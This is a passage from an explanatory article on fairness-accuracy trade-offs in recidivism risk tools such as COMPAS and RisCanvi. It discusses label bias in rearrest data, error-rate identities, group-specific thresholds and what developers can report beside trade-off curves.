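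Bao and colleagues object to researchers using COMPAS as a purely technical benchmark without considering how criminal justice data arise. *Beyond Incompatibility* (2022) lists their concerns:

- Rearrest is not a valid measure of reoffending, so the outcome labels are biased.
- Nobody can correct the labels, because there is no reliable record of the truth.
- The race labels may contain errors.
- Features such as criminal history can carry racial bias of their own.
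- The process that determines which people have labels may distort the sample.

If police over-record offences in one group, its members have longer records before the model scores them, so the bias affects the model's inputs as well as the rearrest data used to measure its accuracy. This can make a correction between groups more useful. But prior arrests may also predict reoffending differently in each group, and equalising the rates of favourable classifications does not fix that.

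Removing the extra recidivists Barenstein identified corrects the sample but does not account for unrecorded offences. *A Causal Bayesian Networks Viewpoint on Fairness* (2019) reports that several studies argue that using arrests and convictions as proxies for offending makes existing fairness tests unreliable. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022) relays advice against demonstrating new fairness methods on COMPAS, because the results could mislead the wider debate on criminal justice.

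These faults weaken both sides' evidence. The measured loss of accuracy on COMPAS, whether small or large, does not establish how much a bound would affect reoffending. Cooper and Abrams (2021), in *Emergent Unfairness in Algorithmic Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Off Research*, criticise research on the trade-off more generally for presuming that accuracy and fairness are inherently opposed.

### Reasons to treat the loss as real

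Poe and Elmestari (2023) dispute that the trade-off depends on the choice of label. They argue that the conflict between accurate outcomes and similar outcomes across groups is an external constraint, not a subjective one. Label bias does not remove that conflict if the groups' true rates differ. In the example with Blue and Green, the loss of 0.07 would be entirely real if the rearrest records were complete.

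Some of the recorded difference between groups of defendants may reflect behaviour. The groups can differ in age, past offending and living conditions, all of which may affect reoffending. Differences between groups of defendants may also not match those between the same groups in the general population. If police arrest Black people on weaker evidence, for example, Black defendants could be less likely to reoffend than white defendants. Population figures on drug use and arrests therefore can't show how often two groups of defendants reoffend.

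Label bias is also likely to vary by offence. Lum and Shah note that researchers have long argued, with some controversy, that arrests for violent crime are less racially biased than other arrests. If so, estimates of the trade-off based on violent rearrests, such as those of Corbett-Davies and colleagues, are harder to dismiss than estimates based on any rearrest.

The New York tool predicted any felony rearrest, a more doubtful label. About 30% of felony arrests in its data were for drugs and 9% for weapons possession. The data came from the peak years of the city's stop-and-frisk programme, which a court later found racially discriminatory. In Manhattan, the data contained 4.51 felony drug arrests per 1,000 Black residents and 0.29 per 1,000 white residents. Lum and Shah could not determine how much of this difference came from policing and how much from behaviour.

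Comparing predictions with rearrests doesn't show whether a tool misjudges risk or rearrest records misstate reoffending. In all but the lowest of the New York tool's risk categories, white defendants had lower rearrest rates than Black and Hispanic defendants in the same category. *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* (2020) describes a Pennsylvania tool that likewise appeared to overestimate risk for white offenders. Both tools may overestimate white defendants' risk, but the same pattern would appear if police recorded a smaller share of these defendants' reoffences.

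### What data could decide

The main unknown is the relative recording rate, which is the chance that police record a reoffence in one group divided by the chance in the other. In the smaller COMPAS file, the base rates of 39.1% for white defendants and 52.3% for Black defendants would reflect equal reoffending if white reoffences were 75% as likely as Black ones to be recorded.

A much smaller difference in recording rates can cancel the loss of AUC from a bound. By a rough calculation, the loss under a bound of 0.8 in the earlier worked example disappears if police are about 90% as likely to record a reoffence in group 2 as in group 1. For a bound of 1, the figure is about 84%. Below these levels, each bound raises true AUC. The calculation assumes that the evidence is equally reliable in both groups and that the model can adjust for race directly.

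Researchers could estimate the relative recording rate by asking released defendants, in confidence, about their offences and matching the answers to arrest records. Suppose 1,000 people in each group report reoffending, and about half of them have a matching arrest record. An estimated relative rate of 0.90 would have a 95% interval of roughly 0.82 to 0.98. With 250 people in each group, the interval would run from 0.76 to 1.07, which is too wide to be useful. Differences in how honestly the groups answer would add an error that a larger sample would not reduce.

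Surveys of crime victims offer a partial check on rearrest records, since they can include offences that never led to an arrest. They work best for crimes in which the victim saw the offender, such as robbery and assault, and do not work for drug possession. They also describe offenders in general, not the defendants a tool scores.

A developer can test whether label bias causes most of the measured accuracy loss by scoring the models trained with and without the adverse impact constraint separately on violent, property and drug rearrests, while holding the total share of people flagged fixed. If it does, the loss should be larger for drug rearrests, which depend heavily on where police look, than for violent ones. A similar loss for all three types would suggest that more of the loss is real, although it could also mean that all the labels are biased to a similar degree.

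Changes in policing provide another way to test for label bias. If a city ends a programme of street stops and the racial gap in rearrests for possession soon narrows while surveys show no change in drug use, the earlier records probably had this bias. Researchers could then take models trained on the old records, with and without the bound, and compare them on people released after the change. If the constrained model has the higher AUC on the new records, the accuracy loss measured on the old records was at least partly an artefact of policing.

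## What a model that meets the ratio can still get wrong

Even if the records of reoffending were perfect, a point on the trade-off curve would give only a model's AUC and its adverse impact ratio. Two models at the same point can flag very different numbers of people, make different errors in each group and pick out different individuals. The curve also includes only models that someone trained, so a better one may exist.

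### How the model reached parity

Chamon, Paternain and colleagues (2021), in *Constrained Learning with Non-Convex Losses*, trained a logistic regression on the COMPAS data, with race as an input. They used Lagrangian training to keep each racial group's flag rate at most one percentage point above the overall rate. On test data, the model had these flag rates:

| | No constraint | With the constraint |
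|---|---|---|
| All defendants | 38.4% | 38.9% |
| Black defendants | 52.2% | about 40.4% |
| White defendants | 24.1% | 39.8% |
| Ratio of favourable rates, Black to white | 0.63 | about 0.99 |

Accuracy was 68.5% without the constraint and almost the same with it. A graph of accuracy against the ratio would therefore show parity with almost no change in accuracy, but it would not show that the flag rate for white defendants rose by almost 16 percentage points. In the smaller COMPAS file, the same changes in flag rates would mean about 375 fewer Black defendants flagged and about 330 more white defendants flagged. The unconstrained model also missed a larger share of white reoffenders than of Black reoffenders, and the constraint reversed this.

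Much of the change came from the effect assigned to race. Being Black raised the estimated odds of reoffending by almost 30% in the unconstrained model and lowered them by 40% in the constrained one, which amounts to a large adjustment by group.

Chamon and colleagues' model flagged about the same total as before, but a developer can reach parity at almost any total. *COMPAS Analysis II*, a chapter of online course notes, gives error rates at every COMPAS score for the 3,696 Black and 2,454 white defendants in the larger file. The next table uses them to work out what happens with a separate cut-off for each group:

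| Lowest score flagged, white | Lowest score flagged, Black | White flag rate | Black flag rate | Ratio of favourable rates | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 34.8% | 58.8% | 0.63 | 65.0% |
| 3 | 5 | 57.5% | 58.8% | 0.97 | 63.2% |
| 4 | 6 | 46.4% | 48.9% | 0.95 | 64.1% |
| 7 | 9 | 17.1% | 18.0% | 0.99 | 58.8% |

The scores don't change, so their AUC stays the same. The three pairs of separate cut-offs would be almost indistinguishable on a graph of AUC against the ratio.

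The two pairs of cut-offs affect defendants very differently. Cut-offs of 3 and 5 add a flag to 558 white defendants, 335 of whom have no recorded reoffence, and leave every Black defendant's classification unchanged. Cut-offs of 7 and 9 remove the flag from 1,943 people, of whom 1,163 reoffended and 780 did not.

Narla (2026), in *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, found a similar pattern in lending, where models flag borrowers they predict will default. Narla used Fairlearn's threshold tool, which adjusts a trained model's cut-offs for each group. On consumer loans from Lending Club, one model had flagged the poorest quarter of borrowers 2.78 times as often as the richest, and the tool brought that ratio to 0.97. But the flag rate in every income group rose from under 4% to about 40%, twice the default rate of 20%. On farm loans, flag rates rose from about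 2% to 16–19%, although only 5% of borrowers defaulted.

The fairness constraint may not be the main cause. The original models used a standard cut-off, while the tool chose cut-offs that maximised balanced accuracy. That measure gives the rarer outcome more weight, so maximising it tends to produce more flags. Narla acknowledges that separating the two effects would require an unconstrained model with the same objective, which the study did not include.

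Narla's ratio also compares flag rates. In every income group, fewer than 4% of borrowers were flagged, so the ratio of favourable rates was already above 0.96. A bound of 0.8 on that ratio would have required no change.

### Error rates and the meaning of a flag

ProPublica and Northpointe disagreed about COMPAS because they compared different groups of defendants. ProPublica compared defendants with the same outcome. Among those with no new arrest within two years, COMPAS had flagged 44.9% of Black defendants and 23.5% of white defendants. Among those with a new arrest, it had not flagged 28.0% of Black defendants and 47.7% of white defendants.

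Northpointe's *Response to ProPublica* rejected the conclusion that COMPAS is racially biased. It argued that ProPublica's statistics did not account for the groups' different base rates and that the scales are equally accurate for both groups. Northpointe's preferred test compares rearrest rates among people with the same flag. By ProPublica's own counts, 63% of flagged Black defendants and 59% of flagged white defendants were rearrested.

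Both sets of figures are correct, and Chouldechova derived an identity that connects them. If p is a group's base rate and v is the share of its flags that are correct, then:

false positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v × (1 − false negative rate)

The identity follows from counting people. Correctly flagged reoffenders make up p × (1 − false negative rate) of the group, and for each of them there are (1 − v)/v wrongly flagged people. Multiplying these two quantities gives the share of the group that is wrongly flagged. Dividing that by 1 − p, the share who did not reoffend, gives the false positive rate.

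The first factor, p/(1 − p), is 1.06 for Black defendants and 0.65 for white defendants in the larger file. If 61% of flags are correct in both groups and the classifier misses 37% of reoffenders in each, the false positive rates are 43% for Black defendants and 26% for white defendants. When base rates differ, a classifier whose flags are equally reliable in both groups must have unequal error rates, unless it makes no false positives or catches no reoffenders.

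Chouldechova calculates that COMPAS would have to miss about 70% of Black reoffenders, up from 28%, to close the gap in false positive rates while keeping its flags equally reliable across groups.

The gap matters when a flag brings a harsher penalty. Chouldechova considers a rule that gives flagged defendants the maximum sentence and everyone else the minimum. If those sentences differ by 12 months, ProPublica's false positive rates imply that Black defendants who would not reoffend serve an average of 0.214 × 12, or about 2.6, more months than white defendants who would not reoffend.

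A bound of 1 on the adverse impact ratio requires equal flag rates, which leaves room to equalise only one of the other quantities. The next table keeps the flag rate of both groups at 49%, COMPAS's overall rate for Black and white defendants, with base rates of 51% and 39%:

| Also equal | False positive rate, Black / white | False negative rate, Black / white | Flags that are correct, Black / white |
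|---|---|---|---|
| Share of flags that are correct | 40% / 32% | 42% / 24% | 61% / 61% |
| False negative rate | 33% / 39% | 35% / 35% | 68% / 52% |
| False positive rate | 35% / 35% | 37% / 29% | 65% / 57% |

All three classifiers have a ratio of 1 and an overall accuracy of 64% to 65%, close to that of COMPAS. But among defendants who do not reoffend, one classifier is more likely to flag Black defendants than white defendants, and another is less likely to. A classifier can equalise the flag rates and both error rates only if it flags reoffenders no more often than everyone else, which would make it useless.

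Some of these classifiers are more realistic than others. Making flags equally reliable at equal flag rates would take a model that separates reoffenders from others much better among white defendants, and COMPAS does about equally well in both groups. Separate cut-offs on COMPAS's own scores give these results:

| Lowest score flagged, white and Black | False positive rate, Black / white | False negative rate, Black / white | Flags that are correct, Black / white |
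|---|---|---|---|
| 5 and 5 | 44% / 23% | 29% / 49% | 66% / 61% |
| 3 and 5 | 44% / 47% | 29% / 27% | 66% / 53% |
| 4 and 6 | 33% / 34% | 38% / 37% | 69% / 57% |
| 7 and 9 | 9% / 9% | 75% / 71% | 77% / 70% |

These figures count any recorded reoffence, not only those within two years, so they differ slightly from ProPublica's.

Moving the cut-offs to equalise flag rates almost removes the gaps that ProPublica criticised but widens the gap that Northpointe considered important. With cut-offs of 4 and 6, 69% of flagged Black defendants reoffended, compared with 57% of flagged white defendants. A judge who saw only the flag would have reason to treat the two groups alike, although their recorded reoffending rates differed by 12 percentage points.

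The shares of correct flags are all too high, because the extra recidivists that Barenstein identified inflate this measure too.

### Different people at the same point

Models with identical group statistics can still flag different people. Suppose a second model scores the six invented people from the AUC example the same way, except that it swaps the scores of B and E, so that B has 4 and E has 7. Both are Blue and neither reoffended, so the AUC stays at 0.72, and the adverse impact ratio, the error rates and the share of correct flags are unchanged at every threshold. But at a threshold of 5, the second model flags E instead of B.

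B might be a 20-year-old with no prior offences and E a 45-year-old with several. A model that relies mainly on age would flag B, and one that relies mainly on criminal history would flag E. Two models that each misclassify about 35% of people, as COMPAS does, could disagree on up to 70% of them if they never made the same mistake.

The curve also doesn't show whose labels changed when the developer tightened the bound, because group flag rates show only the net change. In Chamon and colleagues' experiment, the constraint changed the effect of having many prior offences, so some white defendants with long records could have lost the flag even as the flag rate for white defendants rose. To find out, the developer would need to compare the two models' labels person by person. Retraining on slightly different data also changes some people's labels, even when the bound stays the same.

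### Better models that nobody trained

A trade-off curve joins the best models that a developer found, which may not be the best that exist. In *Efficient Exploration of the Rashomon Set of Rule Set Models*, Ciaperoni, Xiao and Gionis (2024) searched for many good models at once by exploring the Rashomon set, which is the set of all models that perform nearly as well as the best one. Their models were short lists of if-then rules for predicting recidivism on the COMPAS data.

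The models' accuracy ranged from 56% to 65%, and the gap between racial groups' flag rates varied widely. Two models had similar accuracy but very different gaps. A developer who happened to train the one with the larger gap might wrongly conclude that a smaller gap would reduce accuracy. But a nine-point accuracy range is wide, so some of the variation in the gaps may come from weaker models.

Singh and Castillo ran a more targeted search for RisCanvi, the tool used in Catalan prisons. They worked with researchers at the Catalan justice department to turn the legal definition of recidivism into a labelling program and applied it to 17,542 releases between 2010 and 2019. This gave them 17 times as much data as RisCanvi's current training set contains.

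One study first trained point-based scoring systems called SLIM to maximise balanced accuracy. For each SLIM model, it then looked for another scoring system with smaller error-rate gaps between groups defined by age, sex and nationality rather than race, while allowing the objective to worsen by at most 1%. On people released in 2019, the least discriminatory models had error-rate gaps of at most 5 percentage points and a balanced accuracy of about 70%.

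The training sample contained too many recidivists because, for 2015 to 2018, it included only releases that had led to a return to prison. It combined 1,958 of these with 8,177 releases from 2010 to 2014, 44% of which had led to a return. As a result, about 55% of the training sample returned to prison, compared with 29% of the 1,881 people in the test set. Singh and Castillo kept this sample because training on the 2010 to 2014 releases alone gave lower accuracy.

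The table gives results on the 2019 test set. The last row combines 78 of the less discriminatory models by giving each person the lowest score from any of them:

| Model | Balanced accuracy | False positive rate | False negative rate | Largest gap, false positives | Largest gap, false negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RisCanvi | 55.3% | 5.2% | 84.3% | 7.5 points | 15.0 points |
| CatBoost | 70.7% | 46.6% | 12.1% | 11.4 points | 5.4 points |
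| SLIM | 70.0% | 43.0% | 17.0% | 2.5 points | 5.9 points |
| Lowest score of 78 models | 70.6% | 27.8% | 31.1% | 0.5 points | 5.9 points |

The study is good evidence that a simple scoring system can match a complex model while having smaller gaps, but it is weaker evidence for the search itself. Plain SLIM, trained without any fairness goal, already had test gaps averaging 2.5 and 5.9 points, so reducing the larger gap to 5 points is a small improvement compared with the variation between runs. In training, plain SLIM's gap in false positive rates was 30.1 points, so the gaps changed far more between the training and test samples than the search changed them on the test set.

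The solver also never proved that it had found the best model. It ran for four hours on each SLIM model and two hours on each search, so even better models may exist.

Singh and Castillo limited error rates rather than the adverse impact ratio, and measured balanced accuracy rather than AUC, but their results can still give a rough idea of the ratio. In the full dataset, 50% of people under 30 returned to prison, compared with 36% of older people. If both groups had the error rates in the table's last row, the ratio of their favourable rates would be about 0.90. If the model also flagged younger people 5 percentage points more often, whatever their outcome, the ratio would be about 0.81.

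The 78 models agreed much more than their error rates required. Two models picked at random gave the same label to a randomly chosen person 91% of the time, and all 78 agreed on nearly 70% of people. According to a formula that Singh and Castillo prove, 78 models that are each wrong 35% of the time might agree only 54% of the time.

The points for individual features varied greatly from model to model, but the models mostly mislabeled the same people, and their labels differed mainly for people near the threshold. Requiring small error-rate gaps may have ruled out models whose labels would have differed more. Even so, for about 560 people in the test set, the label depended on which of the 78 models the prison service chose.

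Giving everyone their lowest score settles these cases in the prisoner's favour. Compared with plain SLIM, this policy wrongly flags about 200 fewer people in the test set but misses about 77 more who return to prison. Singh and Castillo acknowledge the trade-off with public safety, but argue that when a decision is punitive, the institution rather than the individual should bear the burden of doubt. The policy may work well partly because it offsets the excess of recidivists in the training sample, so it might help less with a representative one.

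### Whether equal flag rates are a proper aim

Chouldechova considers equal rates well suited to jobs and university admissions but hard to justify in recidivism prediction, and leaves them out of her analysis. *COMPAS Analysis II* similarly distinguishes distributing opportunities from taking away freedom. Equal hiring rates help the group that had fewer jobs because a job given to one applicant is usually unavailable to another, but equalizing rates by flagging more white defendants does not free any Black defendant.

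A developer can avoid that problem by only removing flags. In the larger COMPAS file, keeping the cut-off at 5 for white defendants and raising it to 7 for Black defendants gives a ratio of 0.94. This removes the flag from 749 Black defendants, but 420 of them reoffended, so the change may shift the harm to victims of crime.

A second objection is that race-specific thresholds can give two people with the same score different labels. *Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice* (Wu, Blume and Yeung, 2025) reviews the criticism that this makes group fairness a form of latent affirmative action. One reply is that if the data are biased against a group, the same score does not mean the same risk, and separate thresholds can correct for this. Another is that treating similar people alike is not enough to make a model fair, since a model that flagged everyone would pass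 that test.

Wu and colleagues also describe how biased records can reinforce themselves. Police find more crime where they patrol more, and a model trained on those records sends them back to the same places. Requiring equal flag rates limits how much that bias affects defendants, because the requirement does not depend on recorded outcomes. For the same reason, it does not account for any real difference in reoffending.

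Wu and colleagues propose minimising a weighted total of errors while keeping differences in false negative rates within a small tolerance. This targets errors directly and makes the developer state how bad each kind is. But it does not protect people who would not reoffend, because false positive rates can differ widely even when false negative rates are equal, as the example for Chouldechova's identity showed.

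Chouldechova notes that some tools, such as one used by US federal probation officers, direct help to people with high scores. Equalizing flag rates for such a tool could deny support to the group that needs it more.

The best reason to require equal flag rates in a punitive decision is therefore distrust of the outcome records. A developer who trusts the records can limit the classifier's errors directly. If the records seem unreliable, there is more reason to bound the ratio, but the developer should still report who is newly flagged and who is no longer flagged as a result.

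### What to report beside the curve

For each model on the curve, a developer can report:

- The flag rate of each group and of everyone together. The unconstrained model should choose its threshold by the same rule, so that a change of rule does not look like an effect of the bound.
- Both error rates and the share of flags that are correct in each group, along with how often people with similar scores reoffended.
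- The number of people in each group. Narla's COMPAS test set had seven Asian defendants and one Native American defendant. With them included, a constraint appeared to widen the largest difference in flag rates from 0.545 to 0.714 for logistic regression. Among groups of at least 30 people, the difference fell from 0.385 to 0.187.
- How many people gained or lost a flag compared with the unconstrained model, by group and recorded outcome.
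- How often models with nearly the same AUC and ratio agree about a person, and how the developer chose between them.
- How many models the developer tried, and how far the chosen one could be from the best possible if the solver gives a limit.
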